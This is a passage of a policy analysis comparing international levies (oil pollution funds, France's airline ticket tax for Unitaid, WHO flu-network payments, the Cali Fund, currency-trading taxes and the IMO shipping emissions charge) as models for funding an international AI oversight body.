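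Governments might try to persuade the United States to join by limiting its share. The Supplementary Fund once did this for Japan, whose companies received almost 32% of its members' oil in 2005. A temporary rule limited contributors in any one country to 20% of the total, and companies elsewhere made up the difference. The rule lapsed in 2010, after the members' combined oil receipts had passed a billion tonnes a year. In the AI example, the same cap would limit the charge on American compute to $20 million, or $2.22 per H100 equivalent. Owners elsewhere would pay the other $80 million, or $26.67 per H100 equivalent. It is hard to imagine any other government accepting a rate 12 times the American one.

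An AI levy would also need more recent figures than the oil levy uses. The General Fund bases its charge on the previous year's oil, which is reasonable when the total changes little from year to year. AI compute is growing so quickly that a company expanding faster than its rivals would pay too small a share until the next report. Quarterly reports would mostly solve this, but they would mean more paperwork for governments, some of which already fail to submit an annual report for oil.

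### What the payers got in return

Oil receivers accepted the levy as their part of a wider bargain. Shipowners took on liability without fault and compulsory insurance in return for a cap on what they could owe. Oil companies agreed to pay for damage above the cap through a shared fund, which made public anger after a spill less likely to lead to harsher laws against them. Since 1992, the treaty has also protected companies that charter tankers, often oil companies, from most pollution claims unless they caused the damage deliberately or recklessly.

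The industry had started to pay before the treaties took effect. Tanker owners set up a voluntary compensation scheme in 1969, and oil companies added another in 1971. Governments therefore made compulsory and permanent what much of the industry had accepted in principle.

Shipowners and oil receivers still watch how the costs are split between them. After the Supplementary Fund made oil receivers responsible for larger claims, shipowners agreed in 2006 to refund part of what the Funds pay out for certain spills. A newer worry is the growing number of old tankers with poor insurance or none. When an owner can't pay, more of the cost falls on the 1992 Fund, which oil receivers finance. At the November 2025 meeting, many governments warned that this could upset the "delicate balance of financial burden between shipowners and contributors".

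AI developers would get much less from a levy that paid only for oversight. It would not limit their liability for harm caused by their models or compensate victims on their behalf. They would be paying for inspectors who might delay their products. They might gain some public trust, or a single international inspection in place of several national ones, but neither benefit is as definite as a cap on liability.

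Governments could offer AI developers a similar bargain. Developers would carry insurance and pay a levy, part of which would compensate victims of AI accidents, and the law would cap each developer's liability. A cap is worth most to companies that expect very large claims, so the bargain might appeal to developers only once courts had begun to hold them responsible for serious harm. The cap would also weaken their reason to prevent the worst accidents, because they would not pay for all the damage. And AI harms may be harder to assess than a fisherman's lost catch, especially if many companies' models were involved.

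The oil system also gives governments a reason to join that AI oversight would lack. The Fund compensates for damage only in its member states. In 2024, 38 of them had this protection even though none of their companies received enough oil to have to pay. One was Trinidad and Tobago, where a spill that February led the Fund to levy £10 million from oil receivers around the world. By contrast, if AI inspectors stopped the release of a dangerous model, people in every country would be safer, including those whose governments had refused the levy.

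## The airline ticket levy behind Unitaid

Unitaid, which the World Health Organization hosts, works to make tests and medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria available in poor countries. It was designed to be funded mainly by a tax on airline tickets. Participating countries created the tax through their own laws, not a treaty, and each chooses to send money to Unitaid. This let a few willing governments start quickly, but they can also stop at any time. France, the largest contributor, cut the legal link between its ticket tax and foreign aid in 2025.

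### A tax without a treaty

French President Jacques Chirac and Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed the levy. France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the United Kingdom backed it at a conference in Paris in September 2005, and France began charging passengers on 1 July 2006. The five countries launched Unitaid in September 2006, on the opening day of the UN General Assembly, according to UNAIDS's *UNITAID launched* (2006). The process took about a year, compared with seven years for the oil levy, from the convention of 1971 to the first fund in 1978.

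Governments adopted the levy quickly because they already had the power to impose it. Brookings (2016) describes it as a domestic tax that countries have agreed to coordinate, with no global authority to set a rate or collect the money. France only had to add a charge to its existing taxes on air passengers. Countries that disliked the ticket tax could contribute in other ways, as Norway does from its tax on carbon dioxide emissions.

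### Following one ticket

A business-class ticket from Paris to Tokyo includes €120 for the levy, which the airline owes to the French civil aviation authority. The authority assesses and collects the charge through a single tax office in Aix-en-Provence, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Aeronautical taxes* (2019). The airline declares the levy on the same form as the ordinary civil aviation tax, so it adds little paperwork.

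Until the end of 2024, part of the levy money went to the Solidarity Fund for Development, a French fund that also received part of a tax on financial transactions. The fund paid Unitaid and other aid programmes.

The levy originally ranged from €1 to €40 a ticket. France raised its rates sharply on 1 March 2025:

| Destination | Cabin | Before March 2025 | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Europe | Economy | €2.63 | €7.40 |
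| France and Europe | Business or first | €20.27 | €30 |
| Outside Europe, up to 5,500 km | Economy | €7.51 | €15 |
| Outside Europe, up to 5,500 km | Business or first | €63.07 | €80 |
| Beyond 5,500 km | Economy | €7.51 | €40 |
| Beyond 5,500 km | Business or first | €63.07 | €120 |

Private jet passengers faced much larger increases of about €207 to €2,097 each. These figures come from the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Premiers retours sur la hausse de TSBA de mars 2025* (2025), a study by the civil aviation authority.

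The levy applies to departures from French airports. An economy passenger therefore pays it twice on a return trip between Paris and Nice, a total of €14.80, up from €5.26. A passenger on a return trip to Tokyo pays it once. Passengers who are only changing planes in France do not pay it.

### Nine countries, and mostly one

In 2006, according to UNAIDS, 19 of the 44 countries in a group considering the levy took first steps towards introducing it. WordDisk's *Solidarity tax on airplane tickets*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists only nine that went through with it: Cameroon, Chile, Congo, France, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. The list does not include the United Kingdom or Brazil, whose president had helped to propose the levy.

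France has supplied almost 60% of Unitaid's resources over the agency's lifetime, according to an information sheet from the Leading Group (2023), a forum of governments interested in new ways to pay for development. If France had dropped out, the other eight countries could not have made up the loss, because several are poor and have few departing international flights.

France raised €370 million in 2023. Franczak and Abrar put Unitaid's share at €210 million, which may be too high because the Leading Group's sheet also lists €60 million for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Either way, at least €160 million went to something other than Unitaid.

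### What happened to fares and flights

The civil aviation authority concluded that airlines had passed on most of the 2025 levy increase to passengers, and possibly all of it. In June 2025, its index of air fares was 4.4% higher than a year earlier with the increase included and 2.1% higher with it excluded. On flights within mainland France, where tickets are cheap and a return trip incurs the levy twice, fares rose 14.4% with the increase and 9.9% without it.

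This comparison shows how much the tax added to the bill, but it can't prove that airlines passed on all of it, because they might have raised their own fares by more than 2.1% if the tax had stayed the same. At least one airline, Air France-KLM's budget subsidiary Transavia, passed on the cost directly by telling people who had already bought tickets that they had to pay about €5 more to board, according to Travel Tomorrow.

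The effect on traffic is less clear. In July 2011, a French National Assembly report found that the levy had not harmed air traffic or airline jobs, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Air ticket tax in France helps fight HIV/AIDS, TB and malaria*. But economy passengers then paid as little as €1.

After the 2025 tax increase, the number of seats on flights leaving France grew by 1.5%, compared with 4.5% in the rest of Europe. The Ministère de la Transition écologique presents this as a loss of competitiveness, but says its study could not isolate the effect of the tax. The French economy was also growing more slowly than its neighbours'. Passenger numbers still rose, by 3.8% in the second quarter.

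Airlines reacted to the tax in different ways. EasyJet cut its French capacity and moved some of it to longer routes, where the tax is a smaller part of the fare. Wizz Air expanded faster in France than in Europe as a whole. Ryanair blamed the tax for its cuts, but most of the fall in its French seats up to September 2025 came from closing its Bordeaux base in late 2024 after a dispute over costs at the airport. Small regional airports probably suffered most. In 2025, airlines' taxes and charges at French airports with fewer than a million passengers were 42% above the European average for airports of that size, up from 12% in 2023.

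Private jet flights by French operators fell by 21.8% in the third quarter of 2025, while those by foreign operators rose by 4%. The levy applies to departures regardless of the operator's nationality, so it alone does not explain why customers would switch from French to foreign operators.

### The money stays in France

The levy's revenue has always depended on how many people fly. When the COVID-19 pandemic grounded most airliners in 2020, passenger numbers worldwide fell by about 60%. The same percentage fall in passengers departing from France would have reduced the levy's 2023 revenue from €370 million to about €148 million, a loss that a health agency would struggle to absorb during a pandemic.

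Flights recovered, but the French government then diverted the money to other purposes. Its 2025 budget abolished the Solidarity Fund for Development, and revenue from the fund's two taxes now goes to the state, according to Focus 2030's *France's draft 2026 Finance Bill*. The fund was replaced by a budget line of the same name, initially worth €738 million. Parliament sets the amount each year, and ticket sales no longer affect it.

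When the levy began in 2006, a French minister said France hoped it would eventually raise €1 billion a year (Godoy, *Treatment Plan Takes Off*, 2006). After the 2025 increase it was on course to raise about €1.3 billion. None of that is now reserved for Unitaid. The general budget gets 80%, and an agency that funds roads, railways and other transport gets 20%. If the €120 from the Tokyo ticket is divided the same way, €96 goes to the general budget and €24 to transport.

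Meanwhile, France cut the part of its state budget devoted to aid by 26% in 2025 and another 18% in 2026, according to Focus 2030's *Financement du développement* (2026). Before the 2026 budget passed, the government said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale that it expected its contributions to Unitaid and the Global Fund to fall very sharply. By February 2026 it had cut its pledge to the Global Fund by more than half, according to allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria*.

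In July 2026 Unitaid forecast that it would raise $140 million that year, less than half its $300 million target. France and the United Kingdom had both made large cuts. The agency had raised $696 million towards a five-year goal of $1.5 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Unitaid’s Opaque Leadership Search Advances Amid Plunging Budgets, Calls for Reform*.

So French passengers are paying far more than before while Unitaid, the agency the tax was meant to support, is short of money. The French government can choose whether to pass on the money that passengers are required to pay. Unitaid's *2024 Financial Statements with Audit Opinion* (2025) accordingly list its income from donors as "voluntary contributions". In practice, the ticket levy made Unitaid's funding little more secure than ordinary donations would have.

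### The premium flyers coalition

France, Kenya and Barbados are trying to repeat the model for climate and development finance. They set up the Global Solidarity Levies Task Force at the COP28 climate summit in 2023 to find taxes that groups of willing countries could adopt together. The task force commissioned the Dutch consultancy CE Delft to compare four possible charges on aviation. CE Delft's *A fair share from aviation* estimates that a levy on commercial jet fuel would raise the most.

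In mid-2025 some of the governments launched a coalition for a narrower tax on business-class, first-class and private jet travel, which they could present as a charge on a wealthy few. By November it had nine members: Benin, Djibouti, France, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Spain. Members would introduce such a tax or raise the one they already had. They could keep some of the proceeds, since the coalition asked them to invest "all or parts" of the money in climate resilience and fair transitions, according to GreenAir News.

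The airlines' trade association called the tax "fundamentally flawed" and argued that it would threaten air links and economic development in the poor and island countries it was supposed to help. It also said that airlines already pay for climate projects through an international offsetting scheme, which it expects to generate more than $100 billion by 2035 (IATA, 2025). The worry about air links is much more reasonable for an island that depends on tourists than for Paris.

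A year later, no member appears to have enacted a new premium levy under the coalition's plan. France's increase came before the coalition existed. Kenya raised its charge on international tickets in every cabin from $40 to $50 in October 2025. A 2026 law sends the proceeds to Kenyan bodies, including the airports authority, the weather service and a tourism fund, according to The Standard.

Spain had no ticket tax when the coalition began. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, promised in November 2025 to work with other countries on taxing premium flights and private jets. In September 2026 Spain proposed a European levy on fossil fuels and private jets to pay for climate emergencies, as Arantxa G. reported in *España lleva a Bruselas una tasa a combustibles fósiles y jets privados* (2026). Two months later a private jet tax was still an election promise by a candidate from Sánchez's party,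 according to The Objective's *Armengol propone un impuesto a los jets privados* (2026).

Three other members, Benin, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, may be moving in the opposite direction. They belong to the West African bloc ECOWAS, whose leaders announced that member states would abolish all air ticket taxes from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ENSafrica. It would be hard for them to honour that decision and also introduce a premium ticket levy.

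The campaign has since widened. In November 2026 the United Kingdom, Kenya, South Sudan, Spain, Timor-Leste, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, but not France, urged the COP31 climate summit to consider small levies on polluting industries. A report published that month estimated that these could raise $129 billion a year by 2035, according to *COP31 coalition pressing for new levies and taxes on fossil fuels* (Heath, 2026).

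### Starting an AI levy with a few countries

A few governments could start an AI levy in the same way, without waiting for a treaty or for the United States. Each would enact its own levy and agree to send the money to a shared oversight body. They might not need many members, since France's ticket levy alone raised enough in 2023 to run a body that enforces standards, except at the top of Curl's range of cost estimates.

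The ticket levy works because it depends on where passengers depart, which is inconvenient to change. Someone who lives in Paris could avoid the French charge by taking a train to Brussels and flying from there, but few people would do that to save €7.40. A levy on AI compute would be easier to avoid, because a developer can rent chips in another country without anyone having to travel, and its customers may never know where the computing took place.

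A developer choosing where to train a model is more like a passenger flying from New York to Berlin, who can change planes in Paris, Madrid or somewhere else. France exempts such passengers, and it has good reason to avoid driving them away. In 2025, taxes and charges per passenger for a typical long-haul flight were already 51% lower at Madrid than at Paris's main airport, and 63% lower at Dubai. An AI levy that exempted all the computing that could easily move might have little left to charge. A small group of countries might do better to put the levy on AI services sold to customers in their territory, because those customers are less likely to move.

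The group would also have to keep the money out of national treasuries. This could be harder for AI than for air travel, because a levy on a fast-growing industry may soon raise more than the oversight body needs, and finance ministers may want to spend the surplus. The oil levy avoids this problem because the IOPC Funds bill companies directly. Countries could likewise require AI companies to pay the oversight body directly, and set the total each year from the body's budget. A parliament could still repeal the law, but the government could not quietly divert the money, because it would never receive it.

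## Company payments for flu viruses and genetic data

Two international bodies ask companies to pay them directly for using a shared resource, without relying on any tax law. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests pay the WHO $28 million a year because they use its flu surveillance network. Companies that use genetic data from nature are supposed to pay the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085.

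### Paying for the flu network

The WHO coordinates more than 150 public health laboratories that collect flu viruses, look for dangerous new strains and prepare the viruses that manufacturers use to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending these laboratories samples of H5N1 bird flu, because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies contribute in return.

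Companies' contributions include medical supplies. A manufacturer that receives one of these viruses signs a binding contract with the WHO and chooses from six options, which include donating vaccines or antiviral drugs and selling them to the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO has signed more than 100 such contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*.

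Companies also pay an annual cash "partnership contribution". The framework set their combined contribution at half the network's running costs. They contribute $28 million a year, which implies running costs of about $56 million. Most of the money supports preparations in countries with weak health systems. The WHO saves a smaller part for the next flu pandemic and spends the smallest part on running the framework, according to WHO's *Influenza*.

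To find out who should pay, the WHO sends a questionnaire each year to existing payers, to companies and institutions that do flu research, and to everyone its tracking database lists as having received a pandemic-type virus. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) defines a payer as any company that has made flu vaccines, drugs or tests in the past 15 years and used the network in that time. Use includes receiving virus samples, laboratory services or information, including genetic sequences. A company therefore can't avoid payment by working from a virus's sequence instead of a sample, or by not using the network for a year.

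In 2012 the industry proposed dividing the payments among companies based on a combination of three kinds of sales: products sold during the previous pandemic, seasonal flu products and "pre-pandemic" products, which governments stockpile in advance. Campaign groups asked to see the proposal, but the WHO had not agreed to publish it when Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO pharma suggests payment plan for influenza virus use* (2012) appeared. The WHO's public description of how payments are divided is still vague. Its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says the amounts take into account each manufacturer's "nature and capacities". If the WHO used sales alone, a company with a quarter of the industry's flu sales would owe $7 million.

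Like the oil levy, this charge is apportioned and has a good payment record. The WHO had collected $350 million by the framework's fifteenth anniversary in 2026. Full payment at the current rate from 2013 to 2025 would have totaled $364 million.

A report on the framework showed that companies were not meeting their obligations, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO influenza preparedness report shows companies not fulfilling obligations* (2014). In 2018, member states were still discussing how to get manufacturers to pay on time.

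### The nearly empty Cali Fund

Companies that develop medicines, cosmetics or crops often use genetic sequences that scientists have posted in free online databases. A company that collects a plant abroad usually needs the country's consent and must compensate it, but few rules apply to downloading the plant's sequence. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, created the Cali Fund in November 2024 to close this gap.

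Large companies that use the data "should" pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. For example, a company with $30 million in assets, $200 million in sales and $4 million in profit would be large, and could choose to pay either $40,000 based on its profit or $200,000 based on its revenue. A large company that made a loss could choose the profit-based rate and owe nothing.

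The decision names seven sectors:

- pharmaceuticals
- food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and using genetic data
- information, scientific and technical services related to genetic data, including AI

An AI company that trains a biology model on gene sequences is therefore already asked to pay. Companies in these sectors that don't use genetic data are not asked to pay, and neither are universities and public databases. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

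An analysis for the convention estimated that the fund could raise $1–10 billion a year. The fund had $997 at the end of 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). A British start-up, TierraViva AI, had paid in $1,000, which earned $7 in interest, and the UN office that manages the fund had taken a $10 fee.

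Two more companies had paid by October 2026. Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085. Another two had pledged a total of $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At the suggested rates, $5,000 corresponds to $5 million of revenue or $500,000 of profit, each a tenth of the threshold for a large company. So even the biggest payment may have come from a company too small to be expected to contribute.

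Countries were due to set the thresholds and rates at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They agreed on all the major texts there, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). But the conference president's draft decision on the fund, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity), only reaffirmed the existing rates as "indicative" and set up a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. Under the draft, the fund could distribute money before then only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

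### Why flu companies pay

The prospect of good publicity has brought the Cali Fund little money. In December 2024 a British official invited the drug company AstraZeneca to be one of the "frontrunners" that would encourage others to pay. Officials also offered GSK, another British drug company, a chance to join the publicity around the launch. Neither company committed any money, Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed*, based on emails released under freedom of information law. She estimated that AstraZeneca could owe $54–88 million a year and GSK $41–46 million. When TierraViva AI paid $1,000, the British government called it a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Companies have little reason to pay $50 million for good publicity if they can get that much praise for $1,000.

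Trade associations can help organize payment, but they can also organize resistance to it. In a statement to the WHO's board, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA, 2013) welcomed the first "proactive payments" for flu as a major advance. Before countries created the Cali Fund, however, IFPMA warned that the proposals would "stifle innovation". Its British counterpart lobbied the government to keep any payment voluntary, and later asked the government to discourage countries from putting the agreement into national law.

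The WHO can also identify who should pay more easily. It deals with one specialized industry and keeps a record of who receives the viruses, while the Cali Fund covers seven sectors and depends largely on companies admitting that they use genetic data. But this can't explain why AstraZeneca and GSK didn't pay into the fund, since officials had identified both and contacted them directly. Both also make flu vaccines, a product for which the WHO collects payments.

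Legal force explains only part of the difference. The flu framework is a resolution of the WHO's member states, not a treaty, and does not bind companies by itself. However, the WHO's contracts with manufacturers for medical supplies are binding, which gives it a firmer relationship with them than the Cali Fund has with any company. Negotiators for the Cali Fund considered stronger words such as "shall" before settling on "should", and the decision only invites governments to encourage payment. No country has passed a law to encourage it, according to a policy adviser quoted by The Straits Times. Without such a law, a company that pays is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

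A law might be less harmful than companies fear. A consultancy's report for the British government, which Dwyer obtained, compared a compulsory levy on profits or revenue with a flat fee and a subscription. It found that a levy on profits would do the least damage to competition and innovation. A 1% rate would raise about $85 million a year from large British companies that depend on genetic data.

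Access to the viruses seems to matter more. Flu keeps changing, so manufacturers need new viruses and information from the network. A company that refused to pay would risk losing that access, even if the WHO would hesitate to deny a virus to a vaccine maker during a pandemic. By contrast, companies that pay nothing to the Cali Fund can still use genetic sequences in open databases for free. Guterres's proposed technology contribution has the same weakness.

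GSK told British officials in 2024 that it would support considering a subscription, in which organizations that use open databases would contribute according to their size. If databases refused access to companies that didn't subscribe, the Cali Fund would have leverage over them similar to the WHO's. But scientists rely on open access to the data, and the convention's members want to preserve it.

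The Cali Fund is also far more expensive for large companies. At the top of Dwyer's estimate, AstraZeneca alone would pay about three times what the WHO charges all flu manufacturers together. The British trade association called the rates "unrealistic". Two cases are too few to separate the effects of price and access, but price probably isn't the only reason so few companies have paid into the fund. A company with $50 million in revenue would owe at most $50,000, and hardly any companies of that size seem to have paid either.

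### What an AI body could offer or withhold

An AI oversight body could try to copy the flu network by giving developers something they need regularly and can't easily get elsewhere. The body would also have to be willing to withhold it from a company that didn't pay.

The body would find it hard to withhold shared safety data from developers that hadn't paid. Suppose it collected reports of new ways to trick AI models into helping with cyberattacks. If a developer didn't get those reports, its models would be easier to misuse, and the public would suffer. The body could send urgent warnings to everyone and charge only for extra services, such as testing a model before release. That might appeal to small developers, but the largest have their own testing teams.

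Certification avoids this problem, because refusing a certificate doesn't make a model more dangerous. But a certificate is of little use unless someone demands it. The Cali Fund promises companies that pay a certificate that is supposed to free them from further claims for that year. Companies want assurance that national governments will accept the certificate, so that they don't have to pay twice. Two years after countries agreed to create the certificates, the draft decision from Yerevan included a request for them to say what they would need to do to give the certificates legal effect.

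An AI certificate would be valuable from the start if several governments agreed to accept it in place of their own inspections. A developer facing five national inspections at $2 million each could instead pay the international body $4 million for one and save $6 million. The body would have to charge the same fee whether or not it approved the model, so that it did not earn more by approving models.

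Governments could go further and make the certificate a condition of market access. They would need a law to require it of everyone who sells advanced AI models, but it could be a safety law instead of a tax law. They could start with their own purchases, by buying AI services only from certified developers. The incentive would be strong in a large market and weak in a small country that needs the models more than the developers need its business. If the fee were much higher than the cost of inspection, companies could argue in court that it was a tax.

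Chips are the closest equivalent to virus samples, because developers keep needing new ones and have few suppliers. However, an international body would have no chips to withhold. Governments of countries in the supply chain would have to block sales to developers that didn't pay, or persuade manufacturers to do so.

Indonesia showed that one country can start a negotiation by withholding something others need. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle do the same, because ASML and TSMC are hard to replace. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, and most of the developers it would pressure are American. Developers could also keep using the chips they already own, so a threat to stop sales would take time to work.

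Whatever the oversight body offered, it would do better to copy the WHO's fixed total than the Cali Fund's percentages. Under the Cali formula, leading AI companies that are still unprofitable could choose to owe nothing. If the body instead cost $100 million a year and developers split half of that in proportion to their AI revenue, a developer with 40% of the combined revenue would owe $20 million. If that developer refused to pay, the body would lose a fifth of its budget, but the governments paying the other half could keep the inspections going.

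## Global taxes that failed: currency trading and shipping emissions

The levies in use today raise fairly small sums from one industry or a few countries. Two plans were more ambitious and would have charged an activity almost everywhere in the world. Economists and campaigners promoted a tax on currency trading for decades, but governments never agreed to start one. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a charge on ships' emissions in April 2025, then put off adopting it that October and again in December 2026.

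### Tobin's tax on currency trades

The American economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades in 1972, as the post-war system of fixed exchange rates was breaking down. Investors could move money between currencies so quickly that a government risked a sudden fall in its currency if it cut interest rates to help its economy. Tobin wanted to slow this trading, or to "throw some sand in the wheels" of the currency markets, as he later put it.

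The tax would cost short-term traders the most. At a rate of 0.1%, buying a foreign currency and later selling it would cost 0.2% in total. That would barely matter to someone who held the currency for a year, but a trader who bought and sold every week would pay 10.4% a year, more than most such trades could earn.

Tobin thought every country would need to charge the same rate, because trading would otherwise move to wherever the tax was lowest. Each government would collect the tax in its own territory, and he suggested giving the proceeds to the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. But he wanted the tax mainly to reduce trading, and the more trading fell, the less money the tax would raise.

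Interest in a currency trading tax revived after speculators forced Britain and Italy out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates in 1992. This time many supporters cared more about the revenue. Traders exchanged about $1.2 trillion a day in 1995, so a 0.05% tax would have raised about $144 billion over a year of 240 trading days if trading had not fallen. The UN's regular budget was then about $1.3 billion a year.

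In January 1996, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested in a lecture at Oxford that the UN could raise some of its own money through international charges. Within days, Senator Bob Dole, who was running for president, introduced a bill to stop American payments to the UN if it taxed Americans or kept promoting plans to do so.

Dole's bill did not become law, but in 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of the United States' overdue UN dues in stages, provided, among other conditions, that the UN had not taxed Americans and that its main bodies had not formally promoted a plan to tax them. The law made exceptions for the World Intellectual Property Organization, which relies on patent fees, and for other fees that did not amount to a tax. These conditions applied to the overdue payments, so they do not by themselves prevent the United States from paying its dues today.

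European governments were more sympathetic, but few wanted to go first. France passed a currency tax in 2001 and Belgium in 2004, but both laws would take effect only once other European countries had acted. That year, a working group led by the French official Jean-Pierre Landau reviewed possible international taxes for President Chirac, including taxes on financial transactions, transport and arms sales. Chirac chose to pursue the airline ticket levy, which a few countries could start without waiting for the world's financial centres.

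### Trading moves from Stockholm to London

Sweden had already shown how easily financial trading could move abroad. In 1984 it began charging 0.5% on each purchase and each sale of shares, and in 1986 it doubled the rate. After that, an investor who bought a million kronor of shares and sold them at the same price owed 20,000 kronor in tax. But the tax applied only to trades through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid it by using a broker in London.

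The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares moved to London after Sweden doubled its tax on share trading. By 1990, more than half of all trading in Swedish shares had moved there.

Sweden added a tax on bond trading in 1989, at a much lower rate than its tax on share trading. In the first week, bond trading fell by about 85%. The government had expected the bond tax to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it never raised more than 80 million. Sweden abolished the bond tax in 1990 and the share tax in 1991.

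Supporters of financial taxes blame the failures on design. Britain charges 0.5% on purchases of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives and whichever broker handles the trade. Buyers who don't pay the tax may be unable to register as the shares' legal owners. Shares in British companies still trade heavily, and the tax raises billions of pounds a year.

The European Commission tried to avoid Sweden's mistake when it proposed an EU-wide financial transaction tax in 2011. The rates were 0.1% on shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. A bank in the EU would have owed the tax even on a trade in New York. The Commission expected the tax to raise about €57 billion a year, although the tax didn't cover ordinary currency trades.

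EU tax laws need every member's consent, and Britain and Sweden were among the opponents of a tax on financial trades. In 2013 eleven countries, including France and Germany, received permission to go ahead without the others. Estonia later dropped out. The rest supported the tax in principle but failed to introduce it because they could not agree on which trades to tax or how to share the money. Some of the smaller countries feared they would collect too little to make it worthwhile.

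### Charging ships for their emissions

The shipping plan got further. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would have covered ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025). The framework combined a standard for cleaner fuel with a charge on ships that missed the standard.

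Each year the framework would set two limits on the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as from burning it. The starting point was 93.3 grams per megajoule. The limits for 2028 were 4% and 17% below that, according to Bunker Index (2025). A ship would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two.

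Suppose a ship uses 400 million megajoules a year, the energy in roughly 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil, and its fuel stays at 93.3 grams. It would owe:

| Year | Looser limit (grams) | Stricter limit (grams) | Owed at $380 a tonne | Owed at $100 a tonne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 89.57 | 77.44 | $567,000 | $485,000 | $1.05 million |
| 2029 | 87.70 | 75.57 | $851,000 | $485,000 | $1.34 million |
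| 2030 | 85.84 | 73.71 | $1,134,000 | $485,000 | $1.62 million |

The ship emits about 37,300 tonnes a year but would pay for only about 6,300 of them in 2028, so the charge would average $28 per tonne emitted. Small island states had wanted a flat levy on all emissions. At $100 a tonne, that would have cost this ship $3.7 million a year.

The owner of a ship that beat both limits would earn credits and could sell them to the owner of a ship above the looser limit. The buyer could use them in place of the $380 payments but not the $100 payments, as DNV's *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)* explains. The $100 payments, and any $380 payments not replaced by credits, would go to a new IMO Net-Zero Fund, which was to reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries cope with higher shipping costs and switch to new fuels.

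Estimates put the fund's income at about $10–15 billion a year. Transport & Environment, an environmental group, expected about $10 billion in *Impact of the IMO's draft Net Zero Framework* (2025), mostly from the $100 charge, because many of the dirtiest ships would buy credits. A flat levy of $100 on every tonne could have raised $40–60 billion, according to *From Compromise to Consequence*, a study of the framework's effects on the EU. Zaritsky and Patrick report in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (2026) that some researchers doubted the fund could even pay the rewards for clean ships, let alone help poorer countries.

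President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the plan would have raised international shipping costs by 10–20% or more. The charges in the example look smaller than that. Fuel cost $844 a tonne on average across 20 major ports in November 2026. At that price, the charges would add about 12% to the ship's fuel bill in 2028 and 19% in 2030, and fuel is only part of the cost of shipping. Owners could buy cleaner fuel instead, but would have little reason to if that cost more than paying the charge. However, the limits would keep tightening after 2030, and the IMO had not yet set prices for those years.

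The US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping to and from the United States, put the cost to the industry at $53–265 billion a year. Its chair, Laura DiBella, gave the estimate at an industry convention, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). Even the low end is several times the fund's expected income. Part of the gap may be spending on cleaner fuels, which would go to fuel suppliers rather than the fund.

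### From approval to delay

American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan. The other members approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16, according to American Action Forum's *A Global Carbon Tax on Shipping Emissions*. They planned to adopt it formally in October, bring it into force in 2027 and start charging for emissions in 2028.

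The United States made its threats more specific before the October meeting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that countries backing the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, new port fees or visa restrictions on ships' crews. They also threatened sanctions against individual foreign officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework at the UN*. The day before the vote, Trump called the plan a "global green new scam tax" and said the United States would not comply.

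The voting rules helped the opponents, who could delay the framework without having to defeat it. Adoption needed support from two-thirds of the countries in the relevant part of the IMO's pollution treaty, according to Bhatt, in *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net Zero Framework*. A motion to postpone the decision needed only a simple majority. Saudi Arabia's proposal for a one-year delay passed by 57 votes to 49. Another 21 countries abstained, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

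Several countries had changed position since April. Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025) reported that China voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. The threats may not explain every change, but Greece and Japan have large merchant fleets that American port fees could hurt.

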